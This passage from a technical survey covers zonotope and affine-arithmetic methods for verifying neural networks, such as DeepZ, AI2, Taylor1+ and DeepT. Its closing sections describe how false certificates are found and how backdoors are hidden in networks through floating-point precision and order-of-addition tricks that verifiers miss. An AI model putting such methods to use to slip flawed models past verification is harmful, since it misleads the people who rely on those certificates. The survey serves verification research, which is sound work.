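and the equation y = λ(x − l). The slope lies between 0 and 1, so the parallel line that touches the graph from below touches it at the kink. That line is y = λx. The vertical gap between the two lines is −λl, and the Chebyshev line halfway between them is λx − λl/2. Its offset and its error are therefore the same number,

μ = −λl/2 = −lu/(2(u − l)),

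and the recipe returns

y = λx + μ + με,

where ε is a new noise symbol. The offset equals the error because the lower edge of the parallelogram passes through the origin. For an input range of [−1, 3], for example, λ is 0.75 and μ is 0.375.

This is the ReLU rule of DeepZ, a network verifier that Singh, Gehr and colleagues presented in 2018 in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*. Their Theorem 3.1 gives the same slope, offset and error, but with small intervals as coefficients to cover rounding. They present the rule as new. It replaced a slower and less precise rule in an earlier verifier, AI2. They don't mention Chebyshev approximation, but their derivation minimises the same area that Stolfi and de Figueiredo described.

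The derivation considers all parallelograms that enclose the graph and have vertical sides and a slope λ between 0 and 1. The lower edge touches the kink in each case. If λ is at most u/(u − l), the upper edge passes through (u, u) and the area is (1 − λ)u(u − l), which falls as λ grows. If λ is at least u/(u − l), the upper edge passes through (l, 0) and the area is λ(−l)(u − l), which rises with λ. The area is therefore smallest at λ = u/(u − l), where both formulas give −lu. Dividing the area by 2(u − l) gives the error δ for that slope, so minimising the area solves the Chebyshev problem without drawing a chord and a tangent.

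The ReLU itself was not new to affine arithmetic either. Chan's 2007 thesis uses the function pos(z) = max(z, 0) to express the smaller of two quantities as

min(x, y) = x − pos(x − y).

For x in [4, 6] and y = 10 − x, the affine forms are 5 + ε1 and 5 − ε1, and their difference, 2ε1, ranges over [−2, 2]. The Chebyshev rule gives pos(2ε1) = ε1 + 0.5 + 0.5ε2. Subtracting this from x leaves 4.5 − 0.5ε2, or [4, 5], which is the exact range of min(x, 10 − x). Interval arithmetic gives [2, 6] for the same formula, x − pos(x − y).

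Min-range would be a poor choice for the ReLU. The smallest derivative on [l, u] is 0, so the rule returns u/2 ± u/2. This is the same range, [0, u], that interval bound propagation gives, and it loses the output's dependence on the input. The Chebyshev rule keeps that dependence, but its output range is [λl, u], and λl is negative. For an input range of [−1, 3], the lower bound is −0.75, although a ReLU never returns a negative number.

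The kink also removes one of the main advantages of affine arithmetic. For an input range of [−r, r], μ equals r/4, so making the range ten times narrower makes the error only ten times smaller, whereas for a smooth function it would become about a hundred times smaller. Shrinking the input region usually helps by moving a ReLU's input range entirely to one side of zero, where the error vanishes.

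### Sigmoid and tanh

The sigmoid σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ) rises from 0 to 1, and tanh rises from −1 to 1. Both are S-shaped, convex to the left of zero and concave to the right. On an interval that contains zero, they are neither convex nor concave, so the construction from one chord and one tangent no longer applies.

For these functions DeepZ uses a different criterion. Singh and colleagues again minimise the area of the parallelogram, but only among those whose output range is exactly [f(l), f(u)]. The lower edge then has to start at (l, f(l)) and the upper edge has to end at (u, f(u)). The area is

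(f(u) − f(l) − λ(u − l))(u − l),

which falls as λ grows, so the best slope is the largest sound one. The lower edge must not rise above the curve just to the right of l, so λ can be at most f′(l). By the same argument at the other end, λ can be at most f′(u). On an S-shaped curve the derivative first grows and then shrinks, so its smallest value on [l, u] is at one of the endpoints. If λ is no larger than that value, the curve rises at least as fast as the edges everywhere and never crosses them. The result is

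λ = min(f′(l), f′(u)).

This is the min-range rule. Rump and Kashiwagi state it for any differentiable function whose derivative has a known minimum on the interval. For tanh, they use the derivative at the endpoint further from zero. The derivative of tanh shrinks with distance from zero, so this is the smaller of the two endpoint derivatives, which DeepZ also uses.

The offset in DeepZ's Theorem 3.2 also agrees with theirs, but the printed formula for the error does not. It reads ½f(u) − f(l) − λ(u − l), and it should be

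½(f(u) − f(l) − λ(u − l)).

This looks like a misprint, because the paper's area formula has the correct difference and implies the corrected error. For the sigmoid on [−2, 2], the correct error is 0.171, while the printed formula gives −0.099. Even without the minus sign, an error of 0.099 gives a parallelogram that misses both ends of the curve, so a verifier that implemented the printed theorem this way would be unsound.

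The condition on the output range greatly affects the result, and Singh and colleagues give no reason for imposing it. The table shows four ways to enclose the sigmoid on [−2, 2], all with an offset of 0.5.

| Rule | Slope | Error | Output range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interval arithmetic | 0 | 0.381 | [0.119, 0.881] |
| Min-range, as in DeepZ | 0.105 | 0.171 | [0.119, 0.881] |
| Slope of the chord | 0.190 | 0.041 | [0.078, 0.922] |
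| Chebyshev | 0.204 | 0.027 | [0.065, 0.935] |

For curves of this kind, Rump and Kashiwagi use the slope of the chord instead of computing a true Chebyshev approximation, which generally requires an iterative method that they consider too much effort. They find the two points where the tangent is parallel to the chord and place the line halfway between those tangents.

The Chebyshev parallelogram has less than a sixth of the area of DeepZ's. DeepZ's sigmoid rule is therefore optimal only under its extra condition, whereas its ReLU rule is optimal among all enclosing parallelograms with vertical sides. Exact endpoints help in a deep network because they prevent a neuron's computed range from extending beyond what a sigmoid can produce. But keeping them exact loses most of the dependence on the input, especially over wide ranges. On [−10, 10] the smaller endpoint derivative is about 0.00005,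 so the min-range form is practically an interval. Because the rule takes the smaller of the two derivatives, this happens even if only one end is in the flat part of the curve.

DeepZ uses the Chebyshev rule for the convex ReLU and min-range for the S-shaped functions. *YalAA* (Kiel, 2012), a general library for affine arithmetic, does nearly the opposite. It uses min-range for convex or concave functions and, for all others, Chebyshev interpolation, which uses a straight line that meets the curve at two prescribed points.

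### The two-ReLU network again

In the small network from the first section, z1 = ε1 + ε2 and z2 = ε1 − ε2, and the output is y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2). Both inputs to the ReLUs have the range [−2, 2], so λ and μ are both 0.5, and each ReLU becomes 0.5z + 0.5 ± 0.5. With a new symbol for each,

ReLU(z1) = 0.5 + 0.5ε1 + 0.5ε2 + 0.5ε3,

ReLU(z2) = 0.5 + 0.5ε1 − 0.5ε2 + 0.5ε4.

The ε2 terms cancel in the sum, which is

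y = 1 + ε1 + 0.5ε3 + 0.5ε4.

The computed range of y is therefore [−1, 3], while the true range is [0, 2]. Interval arithmetic alone gives [0, 4], which is too loose to prove that y ≤ 3.

The upper bound improves because the forms record that z1 and z2 cannot both be 2. The upper edges of the two parallelograms, 0.5z1 + 1 and 0.5z2 + 1, add up to 0.5(z1 + z2) + 2. Since z1 + z2 = 2·x1, this sum is x1 + 2, which is at most 3. Interval arithmetic bounds each ReLU by 2 separately and gets 4. The remaining excess comes from the gap between the upper edge and the graph. For example, if x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both ReLUs have input and output 1, but both upper edges are at 1.5.

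The lower bound gets worse because the lower edge of each parallelogram, 0.5z, is negative when z is negative. The two lower edges add up to x1, which can be −1. Interval arithmetic uses the fact that a ReLU's output is never negative, whereas the slanted parallelogram includes negative values but fits the ReLU more closely from above. The resulting interval, [−1, 3], has the same width as interval arithmetic's [0, 4].

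Intersecting the two ranges, as INTLAB does, gives [0, 3]. The tighter range can also help later in a network. If the next layer applied a ReLU to y, the range [−1, 3] would make that ReLU unstable and add another error term, with μ = 0.375. With [0, 3], the ReLU would be stable and leave y unchanged.

DeepZ's slope minimises the area for each neuron separately, which doesn't guarantee the best bound on the network's output. Singh and colleagues note that minimising the volume of the whole output zonotope would take too much computation and prevent a program from treating neurons one at a time. In the small network, if both ReLUs use the same slope λ between 0 and 0.5, the range of y is [−2λ, 4 − 2λ]. Raising λ lowers both bounds equally, so the best upper bound needs λ = 0.5 and the best lower bound needs λ = 0. An affine form must use one slope for both edges, while verifiers with separate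 upper and lower lines can use two.

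## How zonotopes passed from program analysis to network verifiers

The network verifier AI2 used zonotopes before DeepZ did. Both took them from program analysis, where researchers had used affine forms for years to bound the variables of ordinary software. Zonotopes also have a separate history in the study of dynamical systems, where researchers kept the set but not the noise symbols used to describe it.

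### Zonotopes for dynamical systems

Wolfgang Kühn's *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect* (1998) deals with systems that apply a map f to their state over and over. Kühn wanted a guaranteed enclosure of every state that a small starting set can reach. Each of his enclosures consists of a centre y and a matrix A, whose columns are the segments that sweep out a zonotope. One step of the method works as follows:

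1. It moves the centre to f(y).
2. It multiplies A by the derivative of f at y.
3. It adds one column per coordinate, long enough to cover the error of treating f as linear.

The columns hold the coefficients of affine arithmetic's noise symbols, and step 3 adds new symbols for the approximation error. Affine arithmetic adds these after each nonlinear operation, while Kühn's method adds them once for the whole map. Kühn wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had yet used zonotopes in numerical analysis, and he cited nothing on affine arithmetic. Neumaier noticed the similarity in 2002, writing that affine arithmetic seemed to be "something intermediate" between Taylor forms and Kühn's zonotopes.

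One of Kühn's tests repeats a cycle of six shears and stretches that together return every point to its starting place. The best general remedy for wrapping at the time was to enclose the set in a rotated rectangle at each step. On this test the rectangle doubles in size every six steps, so after 1,000 steps it is about 10⁵⁰ times too large. Kühn's zonotopes, with 20 segments each, don't become visibly too large over the same 1,000 steps.

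A 2005 paper by Girard used zonotopes for reachability analysis, which computes all the states an uncertain system can reach. Work on neural networks still cites it. For example, *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) verifies language models with zonotopes, citing Girard, and uses the reachability toolbox CORA.

### What a set loses without its noise symbols

Reordering the columns of Kühn's matrix doesn't change the zonotope, so a column's position doesn't identify which source of uncertainty it represents. This causes problems when a later calculation combines a variable from the set with a quantity outside it, but not when the set itself is the desired result.

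*A Zonotopic Framework for Functional Abstractions* (Goubault and Putot, 2009) gives the example of a function f that adds 1 to its input if the input is at least 0, and otherwise subtracts 1. The main program takes x in [−1, 1] and returns f(x) − x, which is always 1 or −1. With x = ε1, their method represents the output of f as y = ε1 + η1, where η1 is a new symbol for the uncertainty about which branch the program took. The difference y − x is then η1, which ranges over [−1, 1].

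A smaller zonotope also encloses the possible pairs (x, y). It is the parallelogram

x = −0.5η2 − 0.5η3, y = −1.5η2 − 0.5η3,

which has half the area of the first one. But η2 and η3 have no connection to ε1. When the main program subtracts its own x, which is still ε1, from y, it gets [−3, 3]. The tighter set therefore leads to a range three times as wide. Subtracting the copy of x stored in the parallelogram would give −η2, or [−1, 1] again, so the set does record how its own variables are related. It only loses their relation to everything else.

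The symbols can also show which input causes the largest error. Goubault and Putot analyse a program that approximates √x on [1, 2] by 3/8 + 3x/4 − x²/8, squares the result and subtracts x. In the affine form of this error, both the centre and the coefficient of the input symbol are negative, which points to x = 2 as the worst case. At x = 2 the approximation is 1.375, whose square is 1.891 instead of 2, which is indeed the largest error on the interval.

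### Affine forms in program analysis

*Abstract interpretation*, published by Patrick and Radhia Cousot in 1977, is a theory for proving facts about all possible runs of a program without running it. An analyser represents the values the variables may have at each line by a simple shape, such as a box, a zonotope or a general polyhedron. The family of shapes is called the *abstract domain*. For each instruction, the analyser applies a rule that turns the current shape into one that contains every possible result. If the shapes are boxes, this amounts to interval arithmetic.

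In 2009, Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot presented an implementation that uses affine forms as the abstract domain, in *The Zonotope Abstract Domain Taylor1+*. They cite Comba and Stolfi for affine arithmetic, and Girard and Kühn for zonotopes. They built Taylor1+ for Apron, a public library that already offered boxes, polyhedra and *octagons* (shapes that limit the sums and differences of pairs of variables).

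One of their tests computes √A for A in [16, 20] by five rounds of an iterative formula taken from industrial code:

| Domain | Range found for √A | Time in seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boxes | [0.51, 8.44] | 0.0001 |
| Octagons | [0.51, 7.91] | 0.01 |
| Polyhedra | [2.22, 6.56] | 310 |
| Taylor1+ | [3.97, 4.51] | 0.001 |
| True range | [4, 4.47] | |

Here the analyser wrote out all five rounds in sequence, so it needed only arithmetic. Most programs also contain branches and loops, which require two further operations.

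### Joins and inclusion tests

After an if-else statement, the program continues from the result of one branch or the other, so the analyser must compute a single shape that covers both. This operation is called a *join*. Loops also require joins, because a loop's first line can follow either the code before the loop or the end of the previous pass.

In an example from Goubault and Putot's 2015 slides, *Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation of Numerical Programs and Systems*, a program starts with a whole number x in [−100, 50] and adds 1 as long as x is below 100. With intervals, one pass turns [−100, 50] into [−99, 51], and joining the two gives [−100, 51]. After 50 such rounds the range is [−100, 100]. Another pass gives [−99, 100], which lies inside [−100, 100], so the analyser can stop because it has found a range that holds however often the loop runs. The loop ends only once x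 is at least 100, so x must then be exactly 100. The analyser needs an *inclusion test*, which checks whether one shape lies inside another, to detect when it can stop.

Both operations are easy for intervals but not for zonotopes. *Quadratic Zonotopes* (2014) points out that two zonotopes generally have no smallest zonotope containing both. Suppose one branch puts a pair of variables on a line segment and the other puts it at a point off that line. Together they span a triangle, which isn't a zonotope because it isn't centrally symmetric. Adding a copy of the triangle, rotated by 180 degrees, along any of its three sides gives a parallelogram, which is a zonotope. A smallest zonotope would have to lie inside all three parallelograms, but their intersection is just the triangle.

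Taylor1+ uses a quick rule that gives one reasonable answer. For each variable, the joined form has the smallest range that covers both old ranges. For each noise symbol, the rule picks the value between the two old coefficients that is closest to zero. A new join symbol, εU, makes up the rest of the width. In the example by Ghorbal and colleagues, x is 3 + ε1 + 2ε2 after one branch and 1 − 2ε1 + ε2 after the other, with the ranges [0, 6] and [−2, 4]. The coefficients of ε1 have opposite signs, so ε1 disappears, and the join is

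x = 2 + ε2 + 3εU.

The joined x has the range [−2, 6], which is as narrow as possible, but the join loses part of x's relation to other variables. The example has another variable, u = ε1 + ε2, which neither branch changes. The difference x − u lies in [2, 4] after one branch and in [−2, 4] after the other. After the join, x − u is 2 − ε1 + 3εU, which has the range [−2, 6].

For the inclusion test, comparing the sets alone isn't enough, because the small parallelogram above lies inside the large one but gives worse results later. Goubault and Putot therefore define a stricter order. They collect the coefficients of the ordinary symbols in a matrix C and those of the join symbols in a matrix P. Then X lies below Y if, for every vector t,

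‖(C_Y − C_X)t‖₁ + ‖P_X t‖₁ ≤ ‖P_Y t‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. In every direction, the join symbols of Y must leave enough room for those of X and for any difference between the ordinary parts. The general procedure they give for checking this solves up to about 2ᵏ linear programs for k symbols, or roughly a trillion for 40 symbols, though they add that a practical analyser doesn't need it.

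Another test of Taylor1+ shows the effect of joins, on a digital filter whose output stays within [−1.09, 2.75]. The analyser computed a range of [−1.18, 2.84] when it treated 20 passes through the loop as one step, but [−5.40, 7.07] for the loop itself. The wider range is still useful, because boxes and octagons gave no finite bound. Polyhedra did better on this filter, with [−1.30, 2.82], but on a larger filter they had produced no result after 24 hours, while Taylor1+ took half a second.

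The same group later improved the domain. *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection* (Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot) combines zonotopes with other shapes to handle tests such as x ≥ 0, which cut a zonotope into pieces that are usually not zonotopes. Goubault, Le Gall and Putot (2012) published a more accurate join that preserves the relation to the inputs.

### AI2 and the ReLU as a branch

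*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) applied abstract interpretation to neural networks. A feed-forward network has no loops, so a verifier never has to test whether one zonotope lies inside another. At the end it only has to check linear conditions on the output, which is easy because affine arithmetic gives the exact range of any linear expression over a zonotope.

A ReLU branches on whether its input x is negative. AI2 handles this the way a program analyser handles an if-else statement. It splits the zonotope at x = 0, applies the matching case to each part, and joins the results.

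In the worked example by Gehr and colleagues, the zonotope before the first ReLU is

x1 = 0.5ε1 + ε2 − 0.5ε3, x2 = 2 + 0.5ε1 + 0.5ε3.

For the part with x1 ≥ 0, AI2 restricts ε2 to [0, 1] and leaves both variables unchanged. For the part with x1 < 0, it restricts ε2 to [−1, 0] and sets x1 to 0, which leaves a vertical line segment. This segment happens to lie inside the first part, so the join is the first part. The join still contains points with x1 as low as −1, so according to the paper, AI2 can't prove that the output is never negative.

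The restriction on ε2 loses no points, but some points are no longer linked to the right inputs. For example, ε1 = 1, ε2 = −0.5 and ε3 = −1 give the point (0.5, 2). Its x1 is positive, yet the restricted form rules out this value of ε2. The point remains in the zonotope because ε1 = 0.5, ε2 = 0 and ε3 = −0.5 also produce it. The restriction is still sound under AI2's definition, which only concerns sets, and this is enough for checking how a network classifies its inputs.

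Usually neither part contains the other, so the join has to build a new zonotope around both. This takes a lot of computation because every ReLU in a layer triggers a split and a join of the whole zonotope, including the affine forms of all the other neurons.

The join can also lose a great deal of information. AI2 uses the zonotope domain from Apron, the library for which Ghorbal and colleagues wrote Taylor1+. Their 2009 join rule works badly for the ReLU because one of the two branches returns the constant 0. Its coefficients are all 0, so the rule always picks 0 as the value closest to zero, and the output no longer depends on the old symbols. In the two-ReLU network from the earlier sections, each ReLU would return 1 + εU at best, and the output range would be [0, 4], the same as with plain intervals.

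AI2 can lose less precision by keeping several zonotopes instead of joining them immediately. Keeping every piece would be exact for a polyhedral domain, but 20 unstable ReLUs can produce about a million pieces. AI2 therefore limits the number of pieces, to between 2 and 128 in the experiments, and when there are more, it joins those whose bounding boxes have nearby centres. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) gives an example of a property that can be proved with two separate zonotopes but not with their join. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compares AI2 with ExactReach, a method without a join, and finds that AI2 scales much better but cannot decide every case.

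Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and photographs from CIFAR-10. They perturbed the images by brightening pixels that were already bright, each by its own amount. AI2 proved substantially more properties with zonotopes than with boxes, and it handled convolutional networks with 53,000 neurons. On fully connected networks with at least 1,200 neurons, it took a few minutes, while Reluplex, an exact solver, took hours.

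### DeepZ and the ReLU as a function

Singh and colleagues, three of whom had co-written the AI2 paper, called AI2's ReLU rule "slow and imprecise". Their verifier, DeepZ, needs no split or join because it treats the ReLU as a function of one variable and encloses its graph in a parallelogram, as the previous section described. Each ReLU changes only its own neuron's affine form, in time linear in the number of noise symbols. The slanted parallelogram also preserves part of the neuron's dependence on the input.

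The new rule isn't always tighter. In AI2's worked example, it replaces x1 by 0.5x1 + 0.5 + 0.5ε4. The resulting zonotope has an area of 5 and contains AI2's, which has an area of 4. AI2's zonotope is smaller in this example because one part happened to lie inside the other.

Singh and colleagues compared DeepZ with AI2 on an MNIST network with 610 hidden units, for perturbations of up to 0.03 per pixel on a 0-to-1 scale. They found AI2 significantly slower and less precise. Fast-Lin, a verifier based on linear bounds, proved as much as DeepZ but took up to 2.5 times as long. The direct evidence against AI2's rule comes from this one small network, although the difference in computation per neuron should matter more in larger ones.

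They also ran DeepZ on much larger networks, using the first 100 test images of each dataset and a limit of ten minutes per image:

| Network | Hidden units | Perturbation ε | Verified | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
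| MNIST, residual | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

In 2018 these were large networks for a verifier, and Singh and colleagues believed that no other system scaled as well while also accounting for rounding errors. But all the networks in the table were trained with DiffAI, a method that itself uses abstract interpretation to make networks easier to verify. DeepZ also verified some networks trained against attacks instead. On one of these, a fully connected MNIST network with 3,010 units, it verified 95% of the images at ε = 0.04.

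Running time rises with ε because a larger perturbation makes more ReLUs unstable, and each unstable ReLU adds a noise symbol. With sigmoid and tanh, almost every neuron adds a symbol regardless of ε, so the running time barely changes. DeepZ was much more precise with sigmoid than with tanh. At ε = 0.1, on MNIST networks of the same design with 4,804 units, it verified 82% of the images with sigmoid and 33% with tanh.

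### Transformers

In the networks that DeepZ handled, the only nonlinear steps were functions of one variable. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also multiply uncertain quantities by each other. Their attention layers compute dot products between vectors that both depend on the input, so a verifier needs a rule for the quadratic remainder, as Comba and Stolfi did in 1993. The softmax function, which turns the scores x1, ..., xn into the weights exp(xi)/(exp(x1) + ... + exp(xn)), also involves exponentials and a division whose numerator appears in the denominator.

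*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced zonotope rules for both operations in a verifier called DeepT. Ordinary noise symbols vary independently in [−1, 1], which suits a perturbation with a separate limit for each input. DeepT's "Multi-norm Zonotope" extends the zonotope to also handle a limit on the total size of the perturbation. For example, if the squares of 100 symbols add up to at most 1, the sum of the symbols can't exceed 10, whereas 100 independent symbols could add up to 100.

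On average, DeepT certified perturbations 28 times as large as the best earlier method could. It also verified that classifications of long word sequences stay the same when any combination of words is replaced by synonyms. Checking each combination separately would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

### Recent zonotope methods

Some newer work also uses zonotopes during training. In *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024), the training procedure computes a zonotope around all possible outputs and a different gradient for each output. Gradients that point towards the centre of the zonotope shrink the output set, which makes the network more robust and easier to verify. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses zonotopes to train and verify a network at the same time. The network learns a barrier certificate,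 a function that separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones.

The noise symbols have also become useful again. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) has notation for fixing the first few symbols of a zonotope at chosen values. Fixing the input symbols gives the possible outputs for one particular input. This requires the link between symbols and inputs, which a set of points alone doesn't record. Not all later work uses DeepZ's activation rules. For tanh, *From Points to Sets* (2026) uses the slope of the chord, as Rump and Kashiwagi did, instead of DeepZ's smaller slope.

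*Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) returns to Kühn's setting, in which a system applies the same map repeatedly, but uses a neural network as the map. At each time step, the paper passes a zonotope through the network, limits the number of segments in the output by Girard's method, and uses the result as the next input. It compares these enclosures with the states reached by 2,000 sampled trajectories. For three-layer networks, the ratio of the enclosure's size to that of the sampled set rose from 1.3 to 4.3 within 33 steps, with a maximum of 6.9. Kühn's zonotopes had followed a linear system for 1,000 steps without visible excess, but approximating a network's activation functions adds new errors at every step.

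## Rounding errors and the growth of noise symbols

The affine forms so far had exact coefficients, but a computer stores each coefficient in a fixed number of digits. Interval arithmetic accounts for the resulting error by rounding outwards. Comba and Stolfi warned in 1993 that this does not carry over to affine arithmetic, where "any kind of rounding is wrong".

### Why rounding breaks an affine form

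Suppose a program keeps two decimal places and computes z = w/3 from w = ε1. The exact coefficient of z is 1/3. Rounding it up to 0.34 safely widens the range of z, but w − z then becomes 0.66ε1, and its range [−0.66, 0.66] excludes the true value of 2/3 at ε1 = 1. Rounding down to 0.33 gives a safe range for w − z, but the upper bound of w + z is then 1.33, which is below the true maximum of 4/3. The coefficient describes how z varies with w, so an error in either direction will make the range of some later expression too narrow.

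Stolfi and de Figueiredo point out that such an error breaks the fundamental invariant, because the value of ε1 that is right for w is then wrong for z. To repair this, the program bounds the rounding error of each coefficient, adds up the bounds, and makes the sum the coefficient of a new symbol. Here the error is less than 0.01, so

z = 0.33ε1 + 0.01ε2.

Now w − z has the range [−0.68, 0.68] and w + z has the range [−1.34, 1.34], and both are sound. The program can safely round the coefficient of ε2 up because no other form contains ε2 yet. A linear operation needs a new symbol only because of rounding, while a nonlinear operation creates one anyway and can add its rounding errors to that symbol's coefficient.

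### Symbols, remainders and interval coefficients

A rounding error with its own symbol can cancel later, so z − z is still exactly 0. According to Rump and Kashiwagi, INTLAB can also store accumulated rounding errors as a single number beside each form, without a symbol. This saves space, but the numbers are added even when the forms are subtracted. For z = 0.33ε1 ± 0.01, z − z is ±0.02.

Errors of this size can ruin a long calculation. Rump and Kashiwagi repeatedly applied the Hénon map, which sends (x, y) to (1 − 1.057x² + y, 0.3x), to a starting box of radius 10⁻⁵. The bounds became infinite after 46 iterations with ordinary intervals and after 74 with affine arithmetic using the separate error number. When INTLAB put the rounding errors into new symbols, the radii rose slightly and then shrank, and they were still small after 500 iterations. In their test with 20 linear equations, using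 new symbols instead of the separate error number made no difference.

Taylor models raise the same problem. Each consists of a polynomial and a remainder interval. COSY INFINITY, the software from Berz's group, stores the polynomial's coefficients as ordinary floating-point numbers and moves their rounding errors into the remainder. For a sum with the linear polynomial h0 + h1·s, where each input deviation s lies within ±r, Neumaier gives the extra remainder as roughly the machine precision times (|h0| + |h1|·r).

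The remainder is an interval, so it is subject to wrapping. Neumaier shows that if each step multiplies the state by a matrix A, the remainder grows at least as fast as it would under repeated multiplication by |A|. For rotations by 45 degrees, it grows by a factor of at least √2 per step, so a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ exceeds 1 after 107 steps. If affine arithmetic adds a new symbol of size 10⁻¹⁶ to each coordinate at every step, the accumulated error after 107 steps is only about 10⁻¹⁴. Neumaier's analysis covers Taylor models without special protection against wrapping. COSY has such protection, and he credits it for the small amount of wrapping in the group's published asteroid calculations.

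A third option is to make the coefficients narrow intervals, as Eckmann, Koch and Wittwer did for Taylor polynomials in 1984. Outward rounding is then safe, because each interval contains the exact coefficient. In the example, z = [0.33, 0.34]ε1 and w − z = [0.66, 0.67]ε1, whose range [−0.67, 0.67] includes 2/3. But z − z is now [−0.01, 0.01]ε1, so the rounding errors no longer cancel. Neumaier had seen no convincing evidence that COSY's floating-point coefficients were an essential improvement on interval ones. He also noted that when the inputs are wide, rounding usually affects only the last digits of a bound.

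### What network verifiers guarantee

DeepZ uses interval coefficients and adds small error values, which it needs because floating-point sums depend on the order of the additions. Rounding therefore adds no noise symbols. Singh and colleagues list floating-point soundness among DeepZ's main advantages and write that Fast-Lin lacks it.

"Floating-point soundness" can refer to two guarantees. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) distinguishes rounding in the verifier's own computation from rounding in the network's. A verifier that accounts only for its own rounding proves properties of an ideal network that computes with real numbers. The deployed network also rounds, so its outputs can differ from the ideal ones.

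*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) introduces GPUPoly, a GPU verifier that aims to cover both kinds of rounding. It uses interval coefficients with outward rounding and widens the terms of every sum by one floating-point step to allow for different orders of addition. This doubles memory use, more than doubles the number of operations and rules out the standard matrix libraries. PyRAT covers only its own rounding. According to *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), its sound mode works only on a CPU, and users can turn it off for speed. Murray lists many other verifiers that assume real arithmetic in both places, including α,β-CROWN, Marabou, CORA and NNV.

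Full coverage can also cost a lot of precision. Murray ran GPUPoly on five networks and measured the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly and GPUPoly certified:

| Dataset | 64-bit network | 32-bit network, GPUPoly as released | 32-bit network, modified GPUPoly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 97.09 | 90.46 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43 | 0.02 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26 | 0.02 | 3.00 |
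| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.46 | 0.00 | 52.13 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.54 | 0.00 | 0.69 |

For 64-bit networks, accounting for rounding did not reduce the number of certificates. For 32-bit networks, the released GPUPoly also does its own calculations in 32 bits, and it certified almost nothing on four of the five datasets. Murray's modified version calculates in 64 bits but allows for the network's 32-bit rounding only in multiplications, so its figures are too high. Even so, it lost most of its certificates on three datasets.

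GPUPoly loses so much because it widens every product as it carries a bound back through the layers, and the small widenings compound. Murray's own certifier instead subtracts a single bound on the network's total rounding error from the final margin. In its most precise mode, it kept 76.6% of its real-arithmetic result on CIFAR-10 and at least 98.3% on the other four datasets. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the networks were trained with a method designed for certificates of Murray's kind.

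### False certificates

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how to find inputs for which a verifier's certificate is false. They attacked MIPVerify, which relies on a floating-point optimisation solver and is supposed to either prove a property or find a counterexample. Using networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, they proceeded as follows:

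1. They darkened a test image until MIPVerify only just certified it, so that lowering the brightness factor by another 10⁻⁷ would make certification fail.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the permitted perturbation that came closest to changing the image's class.
3. They made random changes of up to 2 · 10⁻⁷ to that perturbed image until rounding errors pushed the real network's output into another class.

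The attack needs a separate search for each implementation of the network, because implementations round differently. Jia and Rinard found false certificates for five implementations of the convolution layers, on CPUs and GPUs. They also designed a network for which CROWN, an ancestor of α,β-CROWN, gave wrong results.

In 2021, Zombori and colleagues hid a backdoor in a network by exploiting numerical errors in the verifier's solver. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, tested a range of verifiers on this backdoor. MIPVerify and two others missed it, but DeepZ and the 64-bit versions of β-CROWN detected it.

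Szász and colleagues then built backdoors that work even if the verifier bounds the ideal network correctly. One of them uses a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. In 64-bit arithmetic the result is 1, but in 32-bit arithmetic it is 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. They connected this neuron to a backdoor, and the resulting network classified 98.11% of MNIST test images correctly in one precision and 0.11% in the other.

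Another backdoor depends on the order of addition. Its neuron adds 512 ones, then adds a huge number ω and subtracts it again. Adding from left to right gives 512. If ω comes first, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. A verifier that adds from left to right and widens each step by one floating-point unit computes a range within a few units of 512, which excludes the possible result of 0. The order can depend on details a user would hardly notice. With a simpler backdoor of this kind, increasing the batch size from 1 to 10 images in PyTorch on a GPU changed the accuracy from 0.11% to 98.11%.

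Every verifier that Szász and colleagues tested, including DeepZ, missed both the precision backdoor and the backdoor with 512 ones, although none of their eight test environments triggered the second. They also proved that outward rounding along one order of addition does not in general cover all orders, even with the extra widening that DeepZ uses. GPUPoly takes its widening from the same source, so the proof casts doubt on the claim that GPUPoly covers every order. If the order and precision are fixed and known, however, ordinary interval arithmetic that uses them is sound.

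Murray tested when rounding matters in practice, using a formally verified certifier that computes exactly but assumes that the network does too. On three normally trained networks, its certificates failed only for perturbations of about 2 · 10⁻⁶ or less. At the usual perturbation sizes, a search found no false certificate for any test image. Murray then added a bias of a million to each neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it with a bias in the output layer. This made the output's rounding errors about a million times larger, but accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and for 24 of these the search found a permitted perturbation that changed the class. On CIFAR-10, the same change produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total.

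Rounding is therefore unlikely to invalidate a certificate for an ordinary image and an honestly trained 32-bit network. It is a serious problem if an untrusted party supplies the weights or can choose inputs at the edge of what the verifier will certify.

### How symbols accumulate

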